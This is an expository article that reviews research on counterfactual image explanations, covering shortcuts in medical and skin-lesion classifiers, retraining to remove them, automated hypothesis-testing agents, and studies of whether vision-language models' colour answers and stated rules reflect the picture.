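They also tested a standard ResNet-50 on photographs of rowing boats, using a diffusion model to replace the water with grass. The classifier's answer changed for 68.8% of river regions and 71.5% of sea regions, and it labelled one boat a "tub". The classifier may rely on water to recognise rowing boats, but its answers may also have changed because a boat on grass is unusual. In one photograph, the diffusion model also altered the faces of the people on board and added lettering to the grass. A useful control would be to repaint the water as water and count how often the answer changes.

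### Eyeliner, blood sugar and X-ray exposure

Medical classifiers can predict things that doctors cannot see in an image, so they may be using signs that doctors have overlooked. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks, using photographs of the outer eye and retina, and chest X-rays. They showed the altered images to a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists, who tried to explain why each attribute affected the prediction. The table gives some of the results.

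| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens of the eye | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Perhaps technical: hospitals often X-ray sicker patients in bed, with portable machines |
| Low haemoglobin | Less visible blood vessels on the eye | Known sign |
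| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Social: low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a new sign, linked to gland problems that are more common in diabetes |

The method found the known signs without any medical knowledge, so they serve as a check on it. The eyeliner is probably a shortcut. Thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female, which fits the panel's explanation. The direction of the exposure effect is unclear, because the paper's results section links abnormality to overexposed X-rays, while its summary and discussion link it to underexposed ones.

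The eyelid is the best candidate for an overlooked signal, but that finding came from the weakest of the eight classifiers. It scored a randomly chosen person with high blood sugar higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues present the eyelid finding as a hypothesis and warn against using it for screening. They had not tested whether people with diabetes have paler eyelids.

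Some results went against the panel's expectations. High blood sugar and a pale ring around the cornea both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted blood sugar. The panel found a possible reason in the source of the photographs, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy.

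In another case, more visible blood vessels beneath the retina made the classifier more likely to predict "male", the opposite of what earlier research suggests. The panel wondered whether short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the collection. These explanations are reasonable, but experts can often find a plausible reason for an effect in either direction, so their agreement is weak confirmation. For some attributes, the panel could not describe or explain the change at all.

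Teare had a similar surprise with Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body and can form a coloured ring around the edge of the cornea. He expected the ring to appear when he altered an image of an eye towards the disease, but the edit hid the pattern of the iris instead.

All three explanations are possible. Copper deposits might make the iris harder to see, so the missing pattern would be a real sign of disease. The photographs of patients might have been less sharp than those of healthy people, so the missing pattern would be a shortcut. If Teare used COLIN, its repeated blurring could also have removed the fine pattern, whatever the classifier relied on. Blurring the iris in ordinary photographs and measuring the disease score would test this last possibility. If the score hardly changed, the lost pattern would probably be an artefact.

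### Telling the explanations apart

Closer inspection is not enough to catch an artefact. The specialists in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* could hardly distinguish a diffusion model's altered retinal images from real ones. Further tests could help distinguish between the three explanations, because they predict different results.

| Test | Shortcut | Artefact of the edit | Overlooked signal |
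|---|---|---|---|
| Change only this feature, by another method | Scores change | Scores stay about the same | Scores change |
| Examine images from elsewhere | Feature no longer predicts the label | Either result is possible | Feature still predicts the label |
| Retrain without the feature | Accuracy elsewhere stays the same or rises | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |

The most thorough example is *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), which examined five classifiers that can help distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a public competition. One would expect the classifiers to use the colour and structure of the spot, as dermatologists do.

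For each photograph, a generator produced two altered versions, one the classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant. Comparing these with each other rather than with the original reduces the risk of artefacts, because any change the generator makes to every image appears in both. DeGrave also modified the generator's training so that it would alter a feature only when this moved the classifier's score in the intended direction. Two dermatologists, working independently, then described the differences in thousands of images, in random order and without information that might bias them.

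As expected, the most common difference was in how dark the spot was. In most pairs it was darker in one version, usually the malignant one. But the dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, including how pink it was and whether it had hair or brown spots.

The pinkness often extended over the whole image, as it would under different lighting or with another camera setting. To test its effect separately, DeGrave used a program to shift the colour of all 20,260 images in one collection and ran the classifiers again. The effects had the same direction as in the counterfactual images, so they were not an artefact of the generator. For example, the classifier DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while the app Scanoma rated them as more malignant. A tint from a lamp or a camera is not a sign of cancer, and its effect differed between classifiers, so it is almost certainly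 a shortcut.

The test also showed that how often a change appears in counterfactual images is a poor measure of how much it affects the classifier. The dermatologists noticed pinkness most often with the competition-style classifier, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by up to 0.17 on average.

Malignant versions sometimes had darker skin all over, especially with the competition-style classifier. This could mean that the classifier responded to poor lighting or, more worryingly, to the patient's skin tone. DeGrave tried the same approach here, altering the brightness in several ways, but the results depended heavily on the method, so the question remained open.

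Brown spots on the surrounding skin may be an overlooked signal. They don't appear in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate sun damage, which is a risk factor. DeGrave cites earlier work suggesting that classifiers used sun damage around a lesion to recognise other skin conditions. A later study found that this clue also helped people diagnose one of those conditions, and that sun damage was more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. That evidence comes from patients and doctors, so it doesn't depend on generated images.

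A classifier can still make errors by using a real signal in the wrong way. Brown spots made some of the five classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely, so the five can't all have been using the spots as evidence of sun damage.

### Retraining without the shortcut

DeGrave's thesis also contains an example of retraining, with classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. X-rays usually carry a marker for the left or right side, and in the training data these markers differed between the sources of positive and negative images. Swapping the markers in 20 randomly chosen X-rays changed the score much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Copying the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also had an unusually large effect. These were manual edits of single regions, so no generator could have caused the result.

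Cropping the X-rays to their central 75% removes the written markers, but new classifiers trained on the cropped images did not perform significantly better on X-rays from another hospital. The markers may still have been harmful, because removing one shortcut may achieve little if others remain. The two sources also differed in shoulder position and border brightness, and the networks may have switched to shortcuts that survived the cropping.

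Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactual images to correct a classifier without listing its shortcuts in advance. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) Their example is a classifier for blond hair. CelebA contains few blond men, so the classifier may treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. The correction works as follows:

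1. Alter a photograph of a blonde woman until the classifier answers "not blond".
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person, whether the hair colour has really changed.
3. If the result is a man whose hair is still blond, add the image to the training set with the label "blond".
4. Repeat this for other photographs, retrain the classifier, and start again with the new version.

The procedure fills the gap in the data that allowed the shortcut to develop. Because the shortcut also works on held-out photographs from the same collection, Bender and colleagues measure progress by the share of counterfactual images that the teacher accepts:

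feedback accuracy = accepted images ÷ all counterfactual images judged

This share rises as the classifier comes to require a real change of hair colour before it changes its answer.

Bender and colleagues report that the method outperformed other ways of correcting classifiers on all five collections they tested. They also report that the corrected classifiers performed more evenly across groups such as blond men and blonde women, and were more accurate on the kinds of image where the shortcut had caused errors. The gains were largest when there were few training images and the shortcut was strong.

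Most of this evidence comes from controlled conditions. In four of the five collections, the researchers had planted the shortcut or could adjust its strength by selecting images. The exception was a set of microscope images used to count follicles in rat ovaries. Some experiments replaced the human teacher with a second network trained on data without the shortcut, but a developer who had such data could train the classifier on it instead.

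Artefacts should do less harm in this procedure than when counterfactual images serve as explanations. If the generator accidentally adds a beard or changes the background, the image is still a useful training example as long as the teacher labels it correctly.

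## What does it mean to ask a model what it sees?

In a talk published by AI Accelerator Institute, Phil Teare compares explaining a classifier to hiring an expert. Exam results show how often a candidate is right, but employers also interview candidates because how someone answers shows how well they understand the subject. Teare likewise wants to "ask the algorithm to show us what it knows".

In his first example, Teare took a model that recognises facial expressions and had his program change the goldfish photograph until it showed an angry goldfish. The fins became spiky, the front fin rose, and he saw a frown and the beginnings of a snarl. He concluded that the model understood what anger looks like and how a fish's anatomy corresponds to a person's. He says he learned far more from this than from an accuracy figure.

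Classifiers with equal test scores can rely on different features, just as candidates with equal exam scores can use different methods. An interviewer can tell such candidates apart by asking a question that their methods would answer differently, and a well-chosen altered image can distinguish classifiers in the same way.

Comparing a classifier to a candidate works less well for the answers. A classifier only returns scores, whatever the image, whereas a candidate can give reasons, ask what a question means or admit to not knowing. Teare's program made the picture of the angry fish by changing pixels to raise one score, so the picture also depended on how the program blurred the image and when it stopped. Teare chose the words "frown" and "snarl" knowing which emotion he had asked for. A viewer who did not know might have described the same changes differently.

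The "answer" is therefore the classifier's behaviour on altered images, which people then put into words. This is more like studying an animal than interviewing a person. A rat can't explain how it finds its way through a maze, so experimenters change the maze and watch what the rat does.

### Three senses of "see"

The claim that a classifier "sees" the colour of a goldfish can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

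| Sense | What it means for colour | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | The input contains colour values | Check the format of the input |
| Distinguishes | Activity inside the network differs between a gold fish and a grey one | Compare the activity, or train a readout |
| Uses | The scores differ between the two fish | Change only the colour and run the classifier |

A standard classifier is designed to receive colour, but it may distinguish two colours without using the difference to assign a particular label. When Teare called his classifier colour-blind, he meant that it didn't use colour, although the word suggests that it never received colour.

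None of the three implies that the network experiences anything. A machine on a packing line can receive light from tomatoes, distinguish red ones from green ones and use the difference to push the green ones aside, but few people would take this as evidence that red looks like something to the machine. Whether any artificial network could have experiences is a separate question that tests of scores and activity don't address.

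### What people would have changed

Viewers compare a counterfactual image with the one they would have made themselves. Teare noticed that his shark was still gold because he would have made it grey. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) measured how much generated counterfactual images differ from those people make.

They trained one convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on quick drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. They then randomly picked 50 digits and 30 drawings that the networks had labelled wrongly. Computer science students, 42 for the digits and five for the drawings, edited these images with a simple pen and eraser. For example, a student might read that the program had labelled a 5 as a 3, and be asked to change the image to help the program label it correctly. Half of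 the students editing digits were told to make the smallest possible changes.

Four algorithms worked on the same images. Min-Edit takes gradient steps and penalises every change to a pixel. CEM-PN and VLK add a penalty for unrealistic images, and VLK also pulls the image towards typical examples of the new label. Revise searches through a generator's internal numbers.

The students changed the digits far more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. When asked for the smallest possible change, they made smaller edits, but these were still larger than the three algorithms' edits. Revise made changes about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure of distance. People also added lines more often than they erased them. When the network had labelled a helicopter "mushroom", they drew rotor blades on it, while the algorithms altered a few pixels with hardly any visible effect.

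The next table shows the probability the networks gave to the correct label for the edited images. Each figure is an average over repeated runs in which the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network.

| Who or what edited the image | Digits | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 |

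Part of this difference comes from the task, since an algorithm that looks for a small change stops soon after the label changes. The researchers also averaged all the students' edits of an image into one before comparing it with the algorithms' versions. Averaging removes individual quirks, so the result may look more typical than any one student's drawing. On one test of how well an image fits in among real ones, Revise did better than people on both collections.

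Delaney and colleagues conclude that people edit towards a typical example of the new label, and that most algorithms therefore fail to produce the explanations people want. This is a good reason to doubt that the algorithms' images seem natural to people. But it gives little reason to prefer the human images as evidence about a classifier, because the students who made them did not know which features the network used. Their rotor blades show what they think a helicopter needs.

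The difference matters when interpreting the goldfish example. Someone who expects a typical shark will assume the classifier ignores every missing shark feature, when the program may only have stopped before adding it. An explanation can also satisfy people without informing them. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not improve people's knowledge of the subject, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

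### Turning pictures into testable sentences

One remedy is to treat a viewer's description as a hypothesis. Teare partly did this with Wilson's disease, when the eye in his altered image lost the pattern of its iris instead of gaining a copper ring. He at first suspected a fault, but he went back to the photographs of real patients and found that copper hid the pattern there too. This makes it less likely that the change was an artefact of his program. But he already knew what to look for when he went back, and he didn't test whether the classifier's score depended on the pattern.

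Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, present a method that includes this last check:

1. A counterfactual method alters many images until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A vision-language model describes the difference between each original and its altered version, for example "the red thing became purple".
3. A language model reads all the descriptions and proposes general rules, such as "label 1 means that there is a red object".
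4. A program discards rules whose feature has little statistical connection with the classifier's answers.
5. An image editor adds the feature to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier labels the results.

If the classifier's answer is either 0 or 1, the effect of a feature is

effect = |average over images of (answer with the feature − answer without it)|

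An effect of 0% means that adding or removing the feature makes no difference on average, and 100% means that the feature always determines the answer.

The researchers tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They trained 12 classifiers on six rules, such as "there is a cyan object" or "there is a yellow rubber object", and gave the method no information about the rules. The correct rule had the largest effect for 11 of the 12, including all four classifiers whose rule was only about colour. When the vision-language model described each image separately instead of describing what had changed, the method found the correct rule for only four of the 12.

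The first attempt to describe a classifier for red metal objects failed. The language model proposed "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%. Combining them into "red metal object" raised the effect to 62%, so "red object" alone was only partly correct.

Even a correct rule can have a modest effect. The figure was only 24% for one classifier that did detect metal objects, probably because many scenes contained several and the editor would have had to remove them all to change the answer. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking rules than for measuring how much a classifier relies on something.

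A harder case was a classifier that decides from a photograph of the road whether a car can turn right. Its training images contained a planted shortcut, in which any vehicle in the left lane meant "cannot turn right". In an earlier study, 35% of people who saw only the counterfactual images missed the shortcut. GIFT listed "dense traffic in the left lane" with an effect of 45%, slightly below the 51% for "dense traffic". The two overlap, since a busy road usually has cars in its left lane. But traffic in the middle lane had almost no statistical connection with the classifier's answers, which suggests that the left lane mattered most.

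### An agent that revises its guesses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole cycle of guessing and testing with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. The agent can run the classifier, find the real photographs with the highest scores, and generate or edit images.

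The agent first tests several guesses and settles on one, for example that a classifier gives its highest teddy bear scores in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then describes ten images that should score high if the guess is correct and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores are not far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy bear example, the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear, so the agent changed its guess. It could run up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four.

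To find out how often such an agent is right, the researchers built 130 recognition systems that rely on known features of 18 kinds, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each system combines a model that detects an object with a second model that checks for the chosen feature and lowers the score if it is missing. One system gives its full score only to red buses.

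The main measure is how well the agent's description predicts the scores of new images:

predictiveness = images whose high or low score it predicted correctly ÷ all images tested

Predictiveness rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. The agent also did better than three simpler methods, one of which ran ten agents without self-checking and kept the best description. When a language model judged which description was closer to the truth, it chose the self-checking agent's about 60% of the time in cases of strong reliance, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no preference.

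The agent had the most trouble with systems in which either of two features was enough. The researchers made five systems that needed two features together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and five that needed only one of the two. The agent identified both features in four of the first five systems but only one of the second five. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops searching once it has found one feature. Ten systems is a small sample, but one would expect this result from overdetermination, which also makes the gold colour of Teare's fish hard to interpret.

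The researchers then applied the agent to two existing models, CLIP and YOLOv8, which finds objects in street scenes. They checked the agent's conclusions on generated and real images. The table gives average scores for images with and without the feature.

| Model and object | Feature | Generated: with | Generated: without | Real: with | Real: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
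| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at an angle | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, but on real photographs the crossing mattered a great deal and the classroom hardly at all. Photographs with and without a crossing also differ in other ways. For example, people on a crossing may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Comparing each photograph with a copy that has the crossing removed would be a better test.

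The agent did worse on systems with unusual preferences, such as one that favours aprons worn by men, and Li and colleagues think the language model's assumptions limit which guesses it makes. Replacing the human viewer with an agent therefore doesn't remove bias, although the tests can correct some of it.

### Models that answer in words

Anyone can ask a vision-language model a question and get a sentence back, which makes the interview comparison more literal. On her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes questioning an early example, Visual Chatbot. Most of its training images contained a person, a bird or some other animal. When she gave it a picture of a stick lying on dirt, it described a bird standing on a rock in the snow.

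The system's answers also changed with the wording. It answered "no" to whether bunnies fly but "yes" to whether they can fly, and it answered "yes" to nearly every question of the form "do these have those?". When it could not identify the colour of something, it sometimes answered that a colour photograph was black and white. It had probably learned this phrase from what people say about real black-and-white photographs, so the answer does not show that the system received no colour information.

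Later models are much better, so a more systematic test is needed to tell whether their answers come from the picture or from what they have learned about the world. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) put the two in conflict using a collection called Visual CounterFact. For its colour questions, they chose objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries, and found a picture of each on a white background. A program then selected the object and changed its hue while preserving its texture and shading. This gave 575 pairs of pictures, one in the usual colour and one in a wrong colour.

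The researchers asked three fairly small models two questions. The first, "What color is this strawberry?", is about the picture, so the right answer for a blue strawberry is "blue". The second, "What color are most strawberries?", is about strawberries in general, so the right answer is "red" whatever the picture shows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", wrong colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", wrong colour |
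|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models named an object's colour in the picture almost as well when the colour was unusual for that object as when it was typical, and many of their errors confused close hues such as gold and orange. They did much worse when they had to disregard the picture. When shown a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue.

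The researchers also worked out which answer each layer would have given if it had been the last. When LLaVA-Next was asked what colour most strawberries are, the usual colour became more likely in the middle and later layers, before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. Both answers were therefore available inside the network, although it gave only the colour in the picture.

To influence the outcome, they calculated

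steering = average over the pictures of (activity after "this" − activity after "most")

and added the result to the network's activity as it processed a question. On average, this switched 92.5% of the colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. Because the researchers changed the activity and the answers changed with it, this is better evidence of what the answers depend on than a readout would be.

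### When would you call an apple red?

People can often say what rule they follow as well as what they see. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and vision-language models keep to a rule they have stated. The test images were black-and-white outline drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others had a wrong one, such as a blue strawberry. Plain shapes, such as a yellow pentagon, served as a control because they have no usual colour.

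Participants stated how much of an object must be coloured before they would call it by that colour. They also answered the question "What color is the [object] in the image?" for many drawings. If someone states a threshold of X% and Y% of the object is coloured, the answer follows the rule when it is

- the colour, if Y ≥ X
- white, if Y < X

The researchers recruited 183 people online and excluded ten, eight for repeatedly choosing a colour that was not in the drawing and two for failing an attention check. Each of the remaining 173 judged 90 drawings. Some stated their threshold before judging the drawings and others afterwards. The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

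People did not follow their stated rules closely. Those who stated a threshold first gave 60% on average, but began to use the colour name when about 33% of the object was coloured. Those who stated it last gave 52% and switched at about 26%. When half of an object was coloured, only about 30% of answers matched the stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues argue that people were still trying to follow it but overestimated how much of the object was coloured. More than 80% of answers were consistent with the thresholds people actually applied.

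This is a generous way to judge people. Earlier research cited in the paper found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which may not be enough to explain a gap between 60% and 33%. Anyone's answers will also look more consistent against a threshold derived from them, but the main comparison judges the models by the thresholds they stated.

The stronger evidence is that people treated all three kinds of drawing alike and the models did not. When a drawing contained no colour, four of the models still named a colour for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects, though never for plain shapes. People and Claude Opus 4.6 never did this. When only 20% of an object was filled in with its usual colour, every model named that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white".

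Shapes also had fewer outlines than objects, so the researchers compared drawings with similar amounts of ink and colour. The models and people followed their stated rule less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes, and the table shows by how much.

| Who or what answered | Difference from shapes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People | +2 (could be chance) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
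| GPT-5 | −24.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −29.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | −29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −32.4 |

The models may have misjudged the amount of colour, as people did. When asked for the percentage directly, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated it, which may explain some of their errors. But GPT-5-mini's estimates were close to the truth, and its answers still contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with familiar objects. In one example it set a threshold of 50%, described most of an apple as white, and answered "red".

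The stated rules were also unstable, as models tended to give a higher threshold when shown a drawing with more colour. For familiar objects, Qwen3.5-9B's threshold rose from about 30% with an uncoloured drawing to over 60% with a fully coloured one. GPT-5's thresholds changed much less. A rule that shifts with the picture looks more like something the model made up on the spot than a description of how it decides.

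### Memory against the picture

The two experiments seem to disagree. In Visual CounterFact, the picture overrode what the models had learned about strawberries, but with the half-coloured drawings, the models relied on what they had learned about apples instead of the picture. This is probably because the colour of a partly white drawing is less clear than that of a strawberry that is blue all over, so expectations have more influence. The two experiments also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

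*CounterCount* (2026) found that models often give the usual answer instead of the one the picture shows. It tested 16 models on counting parts of familiar things, first in ordinary pictures and then in ones with an unusual number of parts. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. People remained almost perfect. The models did better when they were told that the number might be unusual, or when they could reason before answering. Directing their attention to the relevant parts of the picture also helped, which suggests that the information was available to them but had too little influence on their answers.

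*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), which also uses images that go against expectations, reports that most models were right only about 30% of the time on questions about an object's colour. The models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested were right more than 80% of the time about wrongly coloured objects. The two studies use different images and questions, so neither figure measures how well vision-language models see colour in general.

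A model's answers can contradict each other. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about objects made of coloured blocks. Even when the model had counted the blocks of every colour correctly, it named the most common colours correctly from the images only 40.8% of the time. Given its own counts as text, it was right 99.4% of the time. It could count the blocks and compare the numbers, but it did not reliably do both when answering from the images.

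### When a stated answer is evidence

Suppose that a vision-language model labels a photograph "goldfish" and adds that it went by the gold colour. Nearly every description of goldfish mentions that they are gold, so the model could have produced this sentence whatever had determined the label. The sentence is evidence about the label only if the model would have been less likely to produce it had colour not mattered. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

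chance of the statement if colour mattered ÷ chance of the statement if it did not

Suppose colour mattered for half of a model's labels, and the model's explanations mentioned colour for 90% of those. If they also mentioned colour for 85% of the other labels, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.06, and a mention of colour would raise the probability that colour mattered from 50% to only 51%. If they mentioned colour for just 10% of the other labels, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%. The explanation could be worded identically in both cases.

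Measuring how much a model's explanations reveal about what it relies on requires tests on altered images. Researchers could recolour the fish in many photographs, note which labels change, and compare the results with the model's explanation of each original label. They could also take a model known to rely on a particular feature, such as one trained to label only red buses as buses, and compare its explanations with those of an ordinary model. If the explanations are the same, they contain no information about the difference between the two models.

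A correct answer about an ordinary picture is weak evidence that the model used the picture. A model shown a red strawberry could answer "red" from memory. Answering "blue" for a blue strawberry is much stronger evidence, because memory alone would have given "red". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a later study of Visual CounterFact, therefore analyses only cases in which the model gives the picture's colour when asked what colour the object is "here" and the usual colour when asked what colour it "usually" is.

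A correct answer about an object's colour shows only that the model can report the colour. The model might correctly say that a goldfish is blue and still label it a goldfish by its outline. To find out whether colour affected that label, someone has to change the colour and ask for the label again.
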